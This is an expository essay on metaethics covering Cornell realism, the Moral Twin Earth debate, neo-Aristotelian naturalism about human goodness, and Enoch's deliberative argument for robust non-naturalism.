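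## Cornell realism and moral properties known by empirical inquiry

Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, who all worked or studied at Cornell University in the 1980s, started from the methods of science, whereas Jackson starts from what moral words mean. They held that goodness is a natural property, and that people can learn what it consists in only from experience, not by analysing the word "good". They thought people had been learning about goodness in this way for thousands of years. Their position, Cornell realism, is the leading form of synthetic naturalism.

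### The comparison with health

Cornell realists often compare goodness with health. Healthy people share no single look, and even rosy cheeks, a sign of health, can come from a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that we recognise health by its typical causes and effects. Food and water promote it, disease damages it, and healthy people tend to have energy and live long. A doctor who knows these connections can judge a patient's health from indirect evidence.

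Cornell realists think goodness has typical causes and effects. Honesty and pleasure tend to contribute to it, and human flourishing and political peace tend to result from it. Sturgeon could therefore reply to Harman that moral facts help explain what we observe.

Health can also take very different physical forms, so an alien could be healthy even if its body had nothing in common with a healthy human body. The goodness of a kept promise is similarly unlike the goodness of a nourishing meal. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, sets out Brink's distinction for dealing with such cases. When a basic property realises a higher-level one, the two are identical if nothing else could have realised the higher-level property. Otherwise, the basic property only constitutes it. The pain and malice in an act of cruelty can therefore constitute its wrongness without being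 identical to wrongness, since a fraud can be wrong without involving either.

Cornell realists call themselves "non-reductive" naturalists, a label that can wrongly suggest they believe in something beyond nature. Sturgeon explained in 1988 that he accepted that moral facts are "nothing but natural facts" and denied only that moral words can therefore be defined in non-moral vocabulary. A non-reductive naturalist in this sense can hold that goodness is a natural property with no other name, and can answer "goodness" when asked which natural property it is. That answer is coherent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that goodness is natural. To persuade them, Cornell realists need to show that inquiry into goodness works like inquiry into health.

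### Boyd's homeostatic clusters

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, proposed that goodness belongs to a type of property that is common in biology and the social sciences. He called it a homeostatic property cluster, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. A cluster of this type meets three main conditions:

1. Several properties tend to occur together.
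2. They do so because some of them promote the others, because an underlying mechanism maintains them, or for both reasons.
3. Their occurring together has important effects.

The properties and the mechanisms together define the kind, and researchers have to find out which ones belong in the definition. Boyd's main example is a biological species. Its members share many features of anatomy and behaviour, partly because they interbreed, but an individual can lack some of these features and still belong to the species. Some populations are halfway between an old species and a new one, and no further fact determines which species they belong to. A sharper definition would be worse because it would hide the gradual change by which species evolve.

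In Boyd's account of goodness, the clustered properties are the satisfactions of important human needs. These include physical and medical needs, and probably the needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. In moderation these goods support each other, as when friends look after someone who is ill. Social arrangements such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. An act, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what unites them. Boyd compared moral practice to designing a car. Economy, comfort and performance can conflict, but a good designer balances them, and better engineering can improve all three at once.

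Boyd used this account to explain hard cases. When two acts promote different human goods, there may be no fact about which act is better, just as there may be no fact about which species an intermediate population belongs to. He also used it to explain why rival moral theories mostly agree about ordinary life but disagree about philosophers' invented examples. In ordinary life the goods tend to occur together, so the weight a theory gives to each makes little difference.

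Boyd acknowledged that his theory rests on optimistic empirical claims about how well human goods fit together. These claims are more plausible for the goods within one person's life than for those of a whole society, where one group's comfort may depend on another group's labour. Boyd remarked that people could explore the need for art only once some classes had the leisure to produce and enjoy it. If the goods of different people often conflict, his theory will leave many of the most important moral questions unanswered. However, he offered it only as a worked example and thought other moral theories could fit into the same framework.

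### How observation and moral theory support each other

People usually argue about ethics by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Critics object that someone who starts with prejudices will only make those prejudices more consistent. Boyd replied that scientists work the same way. They rely on accepted theories to design instruments and interpret measurements, and then use the measurements to improve the theories. This process leads towards the truth only if the original theories were roughly right in the relevant respects and observation can correct them.

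Boyd argued that ethics meets both conditions. He held that observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. If goodness consists in the satisfaction of human needs, people can observe it by watching how others live, by examining their own experience and by sympathising. History also provides experiments of a kind. Boyd thought people could not have understood what democracy contributes to human life before the first limited democracies existed, and that only this experience enabled them to see how morally peculiar slavery was. Writing in 1982, he added that the first socialist societies were beginning to supply evidence about equality.

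Boyd thought that people also started with roughly correct beliefs, because evolution and ordinary psychology make it unsurprising that they recognise many of their own needs. By comparison, the founders of modern chemistry were lucky to guess that matter consists of particles. Boyd considered it a serious mistake to believe, as most people have, that morality comes from God. But biologists before Darwin attributed the structure of plants and animals to God's design and still learned an enormous amount about anatomy.

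These arguments show that people can learn from experience what satisfies human needs. It is harder to see how experience could show that goodness consists in satisfying those needs. Cornell realists suggest testing a moral principle empirically by combining it with other assumptions and checking what follows, but Yasenchuk argues that nobody can test moral principles this way. Suppose someone predicts that unjust societies will be unstable, but a society that denies half its people a vote lasts for centuries. Most of us would give up the prediction and still call the society unjust.

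Boyd could answer that scientists also protect their central principles when a prediction fails, and that we should compare whole systems of belief. That is true, but a successful scientific system usually makes predictions that its rivals cannot match. A utilitarian and a defender of individual rights could accept every finding about democracy and human needs and still disagree about what is good.

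### Railton on what is good for a person

Philosophers usually group Peter Railton with the Cornell realists, although he never belonged to the Cornell department. Unlike Sturgeon, he offered definitions in non-moral terms. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) begins with the question of what is good for a person, which even a moral sceptic can accept as real, before turning to right and wrong.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton works out what is good for him as follows:

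1. Imagine Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances, and who reasons without error.
2. Ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place. He may want quite different things for himself. He has no use for more information, for example, but Lonnie does.
3. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, because of facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the drinks available.
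4. Those facts make it true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

In the last step, the facts about Lonnie determine what is good for him, and the wishes of Lonnie-Plus only reflect those facts. Railton compared this with radioactive decay. A physicist who knew all the relevant facts might judge that an event had a one-in-five chance of happening, but the laws of physics, not the physicist's judgment, would make that figure right. Lonnie's good is therefore objective, although it depends on what Lonnie is like.

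It also explains why Tad, another dehydrated traveller, does better than Lonnie. Tad happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and recovers, because his wants match his interests. Believing that they match would not be enough, since Lonnie could be sure that milk was good for him and still get worse.

Lonnie's interests can change what he wants. After the milk makes him feel worse, he notices a familiar 7-Up sign and buys a few bottles. He feels better the next morning, and after several such trips he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why. Railton thought that creatures who never learned in this way would not have survived for long. But the process is unreliable, and he accepted that many people never recognise some of their most basic interests.

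### Objections to full information

Lonnie-Plus seems a good adviser because he appears to be Lonnie with a little medical knowledge. But someone who knew everything relevant would be a very different person. Don Loeb argued in 1995 that it is far from clear what such a person would want, or why those wants should matter to anyone else's welfare. Complete awareness of the world's dangers might leave Lonnie-Plus depressed or deranged.

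David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that anyone could be fully informed, because some experiences depend on ignorance. To compare a sheltered life with a worldly one, Lonnie-Plus would have to know what each is like to live, but someone who already knows everything cannot know what it is like to be sheltered.

Railton had seen part of the difficulty. He compared it to a measuring instrument that disturbs what it measures. We can often tell how one new fact would change a person's desires, so he suggested that we could perhaps build up to full information one fact at a time. He admitted that this works only if the order in which the person learns the facts makes no difference, which he called "a big 'if'".

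Railton could also drop Lonnie-Plus, since on his view Lonnie's good consists in facts about Lonnie. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is then unclear why those facts, rather than others, count as his good. Railton could instead give Lonnie-Plus only the relevant information, but it is hard to say which information is relevant without already knowing what is good for Lonnie. The objections therefore seriously weaken Railton's definition, but they do much less damage to his more modest claim that people can be wrong about their own good and correct their mistakes through experience.

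### Railton's moral standard and social unrest

A cruel person's interests might include hurting people, and Railton did not deny that satisfying them could be good for that person. He thought we condemn such interests from a moral point of view, which takes everyone affected into account. On his account, the right act is the one that would be rational if everyone's objective interests counted equally. To compare one person's interest with another's, we ask which would matter more to us if we were each of those people in turn. Railton assumed that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers. His theory judges acts by their consequences, as utilitarianism does, but it does not assume that happiness is the only thing good for people.

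Railton argues that facts about what ought to be the case can explain what happens. In his example, a roof collapses under snow because its rafters were two inches by six when they ought to have been two by eight. The "ought" is informative because people build roofs to stay up, and roofs that fall short of that standard tend to collapse.

He thought that societies that fall short of the moral standard also tend to get into trouble. If a society gives little weight to a group's interests, the group's members are likely to be dissatisfied and may rebel, even if they don't believe they are victims of injustice. Low morale, alienation and weakening authority can appear while everyone still thinks the society is just, and later help explain why people change their minds. This is a better answer than Sturgeon's examples gave to the objection that beliefs about injustice explain unrest just as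 well as injustice itself does.

Unrest can also pressure a society to take the neglected interests more seriously. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. He expected moral agreement to come earliest where almost everyone has similar interests and almost anyone can do harm, as with theft and aggression, and latest where power is very unequal, as with slavery and caste. He did not claim that progress is inevitable. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Repression can prevent a revolt, and upbringing can stop people from wanting what is in their interests.

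Railton called his history "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". A more specific weakness is that unrest depends on a group's power to cause trouble as well as on how badly others treat it. Children and future generations cannot rebel, so Railton had to add that other people come to identify with them. A powerful minority, however, can cause unrest when it loses unfair privileges. The mechanism explains why societies make concessions to groups that can organise, but these concessions need not bring a society closer to counting everyone equally.

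Railton also admitted that such broad trends cannot distinguish his standard from close rivals, such as one that gives extra weight to fair distribution. His evidence supports the claim that neglecting people's interests has social effects, but gives much less support to the claim that rightness is the equal weighing of interests, which he proposed as a reform of the concept.

### What moral words refer to

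If "good" has no definition in non-moral words, something else must determine which natural property it refers to. Many philosophers accept that a word like "water" or "gold" refers to the property that causally regulates its use, and Cornell realists applied this theory to "good".

As Boyd states the theory, a word refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These mechanisms include ways of recognising examples, the passing on of roughly true beliefs, and deference to experts. People can refer to a property while making large mistakes, as Newton's followers did when they referred to mass despite being badly wrong about space and time.

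Boyd considered the objection that the interests of rulers, not human needs in general, have often regulated moral language. In the sixteenth century, for example, people spoke of the divine right of kings. He replied that this doctrine could help kings only because people already used the language of rights often enough to talk about things they really needed. If "right" had meant whatever suited the king, the doctrine would have persuaded nobody.

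The theory also protects Cornell realists from Moore's open question argument, since competent speakers may not know which property regulates their use of "good".

### Twin Earth and Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment explains much of the theory's appeal. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear, tasteless liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ rather than H2O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Most philosophers judge that they are not mistaken, because their word refers to XYZ and ours refers to H2O. If one of them said "Water is not H2O" and one of us said "Water is H2O", both statements would be true and the speakers would not be disagreeing.

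Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons applied the same test to moral words in the early 1990s. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise and blame each other and to decide what to do. But suppose that a property described by some consequentialist theory regulates our use of "right", while a property described by a deontological theory regulates theirs. The argument against the causal theory is then as follows:

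1. According to the causal theory, "right" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. So if we call an act right and they call it "not right", both statements can be true, as with the two statements about water.
3. But we and they seem to be disagreeing about whether to call the act right, not talking about different things.
4. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

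The Cornell realist account of reference wrongly predicts that people who use "right" for the same practical purposes refer to different properties whenever different properties regulate their use of the word. Tristram McPherson counts this objection and Moore's open question argument as the two most influential challenges to realist accounts of what moral words mean.

Horgan and Timmons argue in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996) that a realist who accepts this kind of theory becomes a relativist. Boyd had already replied to a similar worry that the subject matter of moral inquiry in each community would still be independent of that community's beliefs (quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, 2026). Timothy Williamson made the same point in 2025. The two properties could both be objective, as they say, but if each community speaks truly when it calls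 its own acts "right", no further moral fact determines which community to imitate. Jackson's theory has the same result if moral debate never produces agreement.

### Whether the argument succeeds

Janice Dowell's reply concerns the third step. Daniel Muñoz describes a version of the case in which pleasure regulates our word "good" and beauty regulates the corresponding word on Moral Twin Earth. He quotes Dowell's claim that our sense of a shared meaning has "no probative value". People's intuitions about their own language are evidence because they have learned to speak it. Nobody has learned the language of Moral Twin Earth, so our impressions of what its words mean may be worthless. Putnam's original case would then lose some of its force too, which is awkward for Cornell realists who rely on it.

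*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu 2018) presents a case that doesn't involve a foreign language. You wake in hospital after a spaceship crash and feel strongly that it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing other people. A nurse tells you that you come from a planet where total happiness regulates moral concepts, and that the crash has scrambled your moral judgment. It seems you can accept all this and still wonder whether pushing the man is right. Because you are asking the question in your own terms, Dowell's objection has less force.

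Other critics accept that we would not really disagree with the people of Moral Twin Earth. David Copp, who explored several replies in 2000, suggested that "right" could be the best translation of their word even if it referred to something else, which would explain why the two words seem to mean the same. Horgan and Timmons (2000), in *Copping out on moral twin earth*, answer that his efforts only make the difficulties clearer. A good translation would not by itself create a disagreement, because what both sides say could still be true. Copp's defenders can add that the two groups have conflicting plans, but expressivists can explain the conflict in the same way.

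Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) tried to show that the two words refer to the same property. They used the idea that some properties are reference magnets, which words tend to refer to even when people apply them imperfectly. People who mistake pyrite for gold are still referring to gold, partly because gold is a real chemical kind and "gold or pyrite" is not. If one moral property is much more significant than its rivals, "right" could refer to it on both planets, and one community would be mistaken. But this works only if there is such a property. Chemistry explains why gold is special, whereas a consequentialist and a deontologist would each choose a different property as the magnet.

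*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* (Väyrynen 2018) argues that Boyd's own theory was never vulnerable to the argument, because it includes a condition about knowledge that critics tend to overlook. On Boyd's definition, a word refers to a property only if the property causes people to use the word and its influence tends to make what they say with the word approximately true of it. Horgan and Timmons's description of the case does not guarantee that the second condition is met. The reply is fair to Boyd, but a critic can add to the case that each community's beliefs are gradually becoming truer of its own property. Cornell realists would then have to show that this is impossible or accept the original prediction.

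Moral Twin Earth therefore refutes only a simple causal theory, and only if we trust our intuitions about the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one critic's view that these intuitions are too unstable to support either side. Even if the argument succeeds, goodness could still be a natural property with many physical forms. But Cornell realists needed the causal theory to identify that property. Without it, they could follow Jackson and let the role of a moral word determine what it refers to. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement between communities creates no special problem for analytic naturalists like Jackson. But following Jackson would bring back Moore's question about meaning, which Cornell realism was designed to avoid.

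## Neo-Aristotelian naturalism and the goodness of living things

Moore, Jackson and the Cornell realists all asked which property the word "good" stands for. Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that this question is misguided, because what it takes for something to be good depends on what kind of thing it is. Philippa Foot, Michael Thompson and Rosalind Hursthouse later built a form of moral naturalism on his idea. They hold that a cruel or dishonest person is defective as a human being, much as an oak with shallow roots is defective as an oak. Philosophers call their view neo-Aristotelian naturalism, because Aristotle also based ethics on what is characteristic of human life.

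### Why a good burglar may not be a good human being

Geach sorted adjectives by the inferences they allow. A red car is a red vehicle, since cars are vehicles, but a small elephant is not a small animal, even though elephants are animals. In Geach's terms, "red" is predicative, since "This is a red car" amounts to "This is red" and "This is a car". "Small" is attributive, meaning that its standard depends on the noun it modifies.

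Geach claimed that "good" is always attributive. A good burglar is a human being, but it does not follow that he is a good human being. Geach also pointed out that if one person sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, they can pool what they know and conclude that it is a red car. They could not learn in this way that it is a good car.

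Geach argued that "good" need not mean something different with every noun, using a comparison from arithmetic. Squaring 2 doubles it and squaring 3 triples it, so there is no single number by which squaring always multiplies. But "the square of" is not ambiguous, and every number has a definite square.

Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the idea in *Normativity* (2008). She called toasters a goodness-fixing kind, because what it is to be a toaster determines what a toaster must do to be a good one. Pebbles are not such a kind, because nothing about being a pebble determines what a good pebble would be, even though a pebble can be good for skimming across a pond.

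A toaster's goodness is easy to understand, but the standard for it comes from the purposes of the people who make and use toasters. An objective standard for human beings would need another source. Geach admitted that there is "much more difficulty" in getting from "man" to "good man".

His claim about "good" is also too strong. He thought it senseless to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event, but "It is bad that the earthquake killed so many people" makes sense. Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, argues that "good" has both predicative and attributive uses, and that the attributive use is hard to explain naturalistically in moral contexts. Neo-Aristotelians can accept both uses. They only need to claim that "good human being" takes its standard from "human being", and to explain where that standard comes from.

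### What "humans have 32 teeth" says

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe suggested that the human species might "have" certain virtues in the same sense that it has a certain number of teeth, and that these virtues could be a source of norms. The number of teeth the species has is not the average number that people have. Many adults have fewer than 32, because of age, accidents or genetic conditions, but "Humans have 32 teeth" is still true as a description of a human being who has developed normally.

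In *The Representation of Life* (1995), Thompson worked out the logic of such statements, which he called natural-historical judgments. Field guides and nature documentaries use them, as in "The bobcat breeds in spring." They can be true even if few individuals fit them. For example, "The mayfly breeds shortly before dying" is true, although most mayflies die long before they can breed.

They also combine in a way that statistics do not. If the bobcat breeds in spring and the bobcat has four legs, then the bobcat breeds in spring and has four legs. But if 60% of a flock are male and 60% are adult, as few as 20% may be adult males.

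Thompson derived standards from these judgments with a simple rule:

1. The domestic cat has four legs.
2. Tibbles is a domestic cat and does not have four legs.
3. So Tibbles is defective in that respect.

The premises seem purely descriptive, but the conclusion is an evaluation. Thompson defended this inference by arguing that we already rely on a conception of the species, or "life form", when we describe an individual organism. For example, cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but only part of growth and self-maintenance in a human. Nobody could tell which it was by examining the dividing cell alone.

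The rule needs a restriction, because not every departure from the typical pattern is a defect. Foot's example is a blue tit that lacks the blue patch on its head but lives as successfully as any other. She counted a departure as a defect only if it affects what members of the species need in order to live their characteristic life.

### From oaks and wolves to people

Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) starts with plants. An oak is tall and heavy, so it needs deep, sturdy roots to stay upright. Oaks should therefore have such roots. An oak without them is defective, but a creeping plant with shallow roots is not.

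Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats from the kill but never joins the hunt is defective, even if it is well fed. This matters for ethics because the defect lies in how the wolf behaves towards the others, not in harm to itself.

Human beings also depend on each other to tell the truth, keep promises, and help those who are young or ill. Foot concluded that people who break their promises whenever it suits them have a defect too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that Foot located this defect in the will, because such people fail to respond properly to reasons. We can blame them for this, unlike an oak with defective roots.

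Hursthouse gave a more detailed scheme in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). According to Settegast, in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends*, she judged living things by how well their features serve up to four ends:

1. the survival of the individual
2. the continuance of the species
3. the enjoyment characteristic of the species, and freedom from pain
4. the good functioning of the social group

Plants have only the first two ends. Animals that can feel also have the third, and social animals have all four. The ends limit each other, so a trait does not count as good just because it serves one of them.

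Hursthouse thought that human beings have the same four ends. She denied that reason adds a fifth, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife. Honesty is a virtue partly because lies destroy the trust that friendship requires, and because science depends on a love of truth.

Several critics have asked why the standard should come from our species and not from some other kind we belong to. John Lemos answers that an animal can be a good mammal only by being a good lion, or a good member of some other species, just as a chair is a good piece of furniture only by being a good chair. Hursthouse adds that "person", meaning a self-conscious being, has too little content to supply a standard. These replies explain why "human being" is a more informative kind than "mammal" or "person", but they do not show that the standard for being a good human being matters more than the standard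 for being a good burglar. Whether it does depends on whether natural facts can give people reasons.

### Whether biology recognises natural goodness

On a common account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. The heart's function is to pump blood, because animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more descendants. But selection can favour a trait that benefits neither the group nor the species. When male lions take over a pride, they often kill the cubs, which helps the new males reproduce because the mothers become fertile again sooner.

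William FitzPatrick developed the resulting objection in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000). If functions of this kind set the standard for living things, natural goodness has no moral weight. A man who killed his stepchildren would be morally no better for having a trait that had spread his ancestors' genes. If something else sets the standard, neo-Aristotelians cannot claim support from evolutionary biology.

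Thompson replied that natural-historical judgments are not hypotheses about the past. This is plausible, since William Harvey worked out the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Parisa Moosavi appeals to another account of functions, on which a part's function is what it now contributes to maintaining the organism. Other defenders argue that biologists rely on judgments about life forms whenever they identify something as an organism.

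Tim Lewens objects that such judgments may only be a useful way of thinking, and that it is unclear what makes one of them true and a competing one false. For example, male lions regularly kill cubs, so this behavior seems to belong in a field guide. By Thompson's rule, a male that spared the cubs would then be defective. Someone who leaves the killing out because it is bad for the pride is already using a standard to choose which facts to include.

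The defenders have a good case that functions need not be defined by evolutionary history. This supports Foot's claims about oaks, whose roots plainly help to keep them alive. But it does not show that justice is good in human beings in the same way that deep roots are good in oaks.

### Characteristic behaviour that is bad

People often favour their own group and distrust outsiders. If this tendency belongs to the natural history of human beings, Thompson's rule implies that someone who welcomes strangers is defective. Hursthouse's four ends may not help, because a group could function very well by robbing its neighbours. Moral Apologetics' summary of John Hare's *God's Command* similarly objects that her account cannot explain why some dispositions to pursue the four ends are good and others are not.

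Some choices that are not vices also seem bad when judged by these ends. A monk's celibacy, for example, does nothing to continue the species. Foot replied that being unable to have children is a defect but choosing not to have them need not be one, because "human good is not the same as plant or animal good".

Hursthouse attributed the difference to our ability to reason. Unlike wolves, people can question any custom of their group and change it. It is therefore characteristic of human beings to act for reasons, not to follow any one way of life. So even if hostility to outsiders were universal, it would be a virtue only if people had good reason for it.

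This answers the objection, but only by making good reasoning the main test of which human traits are virtues. If reasoning well meant serving survival and reproduction, the monk would be a problem again. If it means giving proper weight to promises and to other people's suffering, the account assumes much of the morality it was supposed to derive from human nature. Levy (2009) concludes that natural goodness cannot support either an account of practical rationality or a traditional list of virtues.

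### Knowing human nature from within

Foot did not think she had to define rationality first and derive morality from it. She thought a farm boy from the Sudetenland acted rationally when he accepted execution rather than join the SS, and that any theory of rationality that implies otherwise should be rejected. This is a reasonable way to test a theory, but it uses a moral judgment to decide what good human reasoning is.

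Hursthouse accepted that we can defend our ethical beliefs only by relying on other ethical beliefs, as in reflective equilibrium. She borrowed Otto Neurath's image of sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, one plank at a time, to show how people might eventually replace their whole outlook. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but non-naturalists can use the same method, so its success would not show that moral facts are natural.

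Thompson offers a more ambitious answer in *Apprehending Human Form* (2007). A man who gets up to put a camera away knows what he is doing without observing himself, though someone else could learn the same fact by watching him. Thompson suggests that people may similarly know from within what sound human reasoning is, so their moral knowledge could be about a natural species without coming from biology.

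With the camera, an observer can confirm what the man knows. It is much less clear that a Martian scientist could confirm that justice is part of sound human reasoning. The Martian would see people keep and break promises, and would need some way to tell which was the defect. Thompson says that we ourselves can judge what is sound in human beings only by applying our fundamental practical judgments. This leaves very little connection with scientific inquiry.

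His view also raises a doubt about whether morality is objective. He allows that justice might have no place in the lives of intelligent Martians. That alone doesn't threaten objectivity, since a fact about human beings can be objective without holding for Martians. But in an appendix to *The Representation of Life* he adds that our operating with thoughts about justice is "part of what makes these thoughts true". One person's indifference could not make injustice acceptable on this view, but the truth about justice would still depend partly on what human beings characteristically treat as a reason, which a strict realist cannot accept.

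### McDowell's wider notion of nature

John McDowell, in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), imagined a wolf that gains the ability to reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can ask why it should not skip the hunt and still eat its share. McDowell concluded that facts about what a species needs cannot by themselves settle what a rational member of that species should do.

McDowell held that reasons are part of nature. Through upbringing, people acquire what he called a second nature, a set of habits of thought and feeling that enables them to recognise reasons. Someone brought up well sees another person's distress as a reason to help. Acquiring a second nature is as normal for human animals as learning to speak. In his view, moral reasons seem out of place only if we assume that nature contains nothing but what the natural sciences describe.

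This explains how an animal could come to respond to reasons without any supernatural faculty, but it explains much less about the reasons themselves. Some people grow up believing that a daughter's disobedience is a reason to kill her, and their upbringing is as natural a process as anyone else's. McDowell can say that this upbringing has distorted their view, but he relies on ethical argument to show it and denies that any neutral standpoint is available.

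His answer rejects the assumption that moral values must belong to the world that science describes, so it does not solve the placement problem as originally stated. Hursthouse's appeal to ethical reflection and Thompson's appeal to knowledge from within do not solve that problem either, unless the standards for good human reasoning are open to scientific study.

Philosophers disagree about whether Foot's later view is still naturalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Micah Lott's argument that the view is compatible with irreducible normative facts, which non-naturalists accept. Moosavi replies that for Foot moral facts concern what makes a certain kind of living thing good, and so belong to the natural order. But a fact about a living thing need not be a natural fact, since Moore's non-natural goodness could also belong to human lives.

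The neo-Aristotelian account does offer a solution in its claim about human needs, which scientists can study. A naturalist could identify the virtues with the traits that help people meet those needs. This is close to Boyd's proposal and has the same difficulty when people's needs conflict, because the natural history of the species does not determine whose needs count.

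## Robust non-naturalism and irreducible moral facts

Non-naturalists believe in objective moral facts in addition to the facts that science studies. Those who fully accept that moral facts are an addition to the world often call themselves robust realists. G. E. Moore held an early version of the view, and its recent defenders include Russ Shafer-Landau, David Enoch, Erik Wielenberg and William FitzPatrick.

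For much of the twentieth century the view had few followers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Thomas Baldwin's explanation that philosophers thought Moore had refuted naturalism but could not believe his alternative, and so gave up on objective moral facts. Cuneo, in a review of Wielenberg's *Robust Ethics* (2014), remarks that nobody twenty-five years earlier would have predicted that robust realism would become the liveliest research programme in metaethics.

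### What non-naturalists add to the world

Suikkanen illustrates the view with a story in which God creates every object in our world with all its natural properties. Naturalists think the moral properties now exist too. Non-naturalists think that animals are already in pain, but nothing is bad or wrong until God adds the moral properties, along with laws that connect them to the natural ones. The story isn't meant literally, because most non-naturalists think these connections are necessary, so not even God could create cruelty without its wrongness.

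Non-naturalists leave everything except moral facts to science. They accept whatever physiologists discover about pain and whatever psychologists discover about cruelty. As Hayward (2019) notes in *Immoral realism*, almost all non-naturalists also think that moral facts cause nothing, so accepting these facts doesn't require changing any scientific explanation.

Cornell realists such as Sturgeon also call moral properties irreducible, but they mean only that no non-moral words express them. FitzPatrick goes further in a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (Brady, 2011). He claims that only normative words can capture goodness because the property itself is normative. On his view, even an endless description of the world in natural terms would leave goodness out.

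Non-naturalists disagree about whether natural facts could constitute moral ones. Shafer-Landau thinks that natural facts constitute the wrongness of a particular theft, as bronze constitutes a statue, but that wrongness itself is not a natural property. FitzPatrick denies that natural facts could constitute moral ones, and defines non-naturalism as the view that moral properties are neither proper subjects for science nor constructible from properties that are.

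Shafer-Landau's version adds less to the world, though what it adds is less clear. *A Critical Assessment of Shafer-Landau's Ethical Non-Naturalism* argues that his moral properties are really emergent, meaning that they are new properties arising from natural ones, not just arrangements of them. If that is right, he is closer to FitzPatrick than his talk of constitution suggests. In *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, Chappell thinks the important question is whether there are irreducibly normative facts beyond the familiar natural ones, and that whether to call them "natural" is only a matter of classification.

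### Enoch's argument from deliberation

Enoch first developed his main argument for such facts in his dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), and gave its fullest version in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He modelled it on an argument in the philosophy of mathematics that we should believe in numbers because scientists cannot explain the world without them. Enoch concedes that we do not need irreducibly normative truths to explain anything, but argues that we need them to deliberate.

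In outline, the argument is as follows.

1. We are justified in believing in whatever is indispensable to a project that we cannot rationally give up.
2. Explaining the world is a project of this kind, which is why we are justified in believing in electrons.
3. Deliberating about what to do is also a project of this kind.
4. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberating.
5. So we are justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

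For Enoch, something is indispensable to a project if doing without it would undermine or weaken our reasons for engaging in the project at all. McPherson and Plunkett (2014), in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, report that he contrasts this with sleep. Scientists need sleep to do research, but sleep only enables research and is not part of what makes it worth doing.

Suppose that Ana, a nurse, has been offered a much better job in another city just as her father is becoming frail. She wants to know what she has most reason to do, not to predict what she will do. Tossing a coin, as she might to choose between two identical tins of soup, would not answer her question. She thinks about her father's needs, her career and whether her brother could help, and she assumes that some answers are better than others and that she could get it wrong. If she became convinced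 that nothing counted in favour of either choice, weighing them up would be pointless. She could still ask which she wanted more, but she can also wonder whether that desire is worth acting on. Enoch concludes that by deliberating she commits herself to truths about reasons that she discovers rather than creates, and she cannot rationally give up deliberating altogether.

The first premise is the most ambitious. Enoch supports it by asking why we may trust our most basic ways of forming beliefs. We trust a DNA test because we have other evidence that such tests are reliable. But we have to trust perception, memory and inference to the best explanation before we have independent evidence for them, since any check would rely on them. Enoch answers that we may rely on these methods because we need them for projects that we cannot rationally give up. If so, Harman's explanatory requirement loses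 its special authority, because beliefs we need for deliberation have the same kind of support as beliefs we need for explanation.

In a 2007 paper, Enoch relied on the idea that we cannot help deliberating. McPherson and Plunkett object that if a designer doomed some creatures to pursue a worthless project, this would hardly justify them in believing whatever the project required. By 2011 Enoch argued instead that giving up deliberation would be irrational. This is an improvement, but it makes the third premise a normative claim. Error theorists such as Olson and Streumer, who reject all irreducible reasons, can deny that we have any such reason to keep deliberating. The argument works better for people who already accept that some things are irrational but are unsure what such facts consist in.

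### Whether we can infer truth from need

McPherson and Plunkett challenge the first premise with a thought experiment. Hallie has taken a drug that lets her believe things at will. A demon who sings terribly threatens to torture every sentient being unless she believes that he sounds exactly like Ray Charles. Hallie plainly ought to form the belief, but she has no evidence for it. McPherson and Plunkett conclude that a belief can be morally necessary without being justified in the sense that matters to inquiry, which requires some positive connection with truth. They think Enoch's argument supplies only the wrong kind of justification.

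Deliberation may also depend on other beliefs that could easily be false. Perhaps Ana cannot weigh her options without believing that the past has not settled which one she will choose, but it would be strange to conclude from this that determinism is false.

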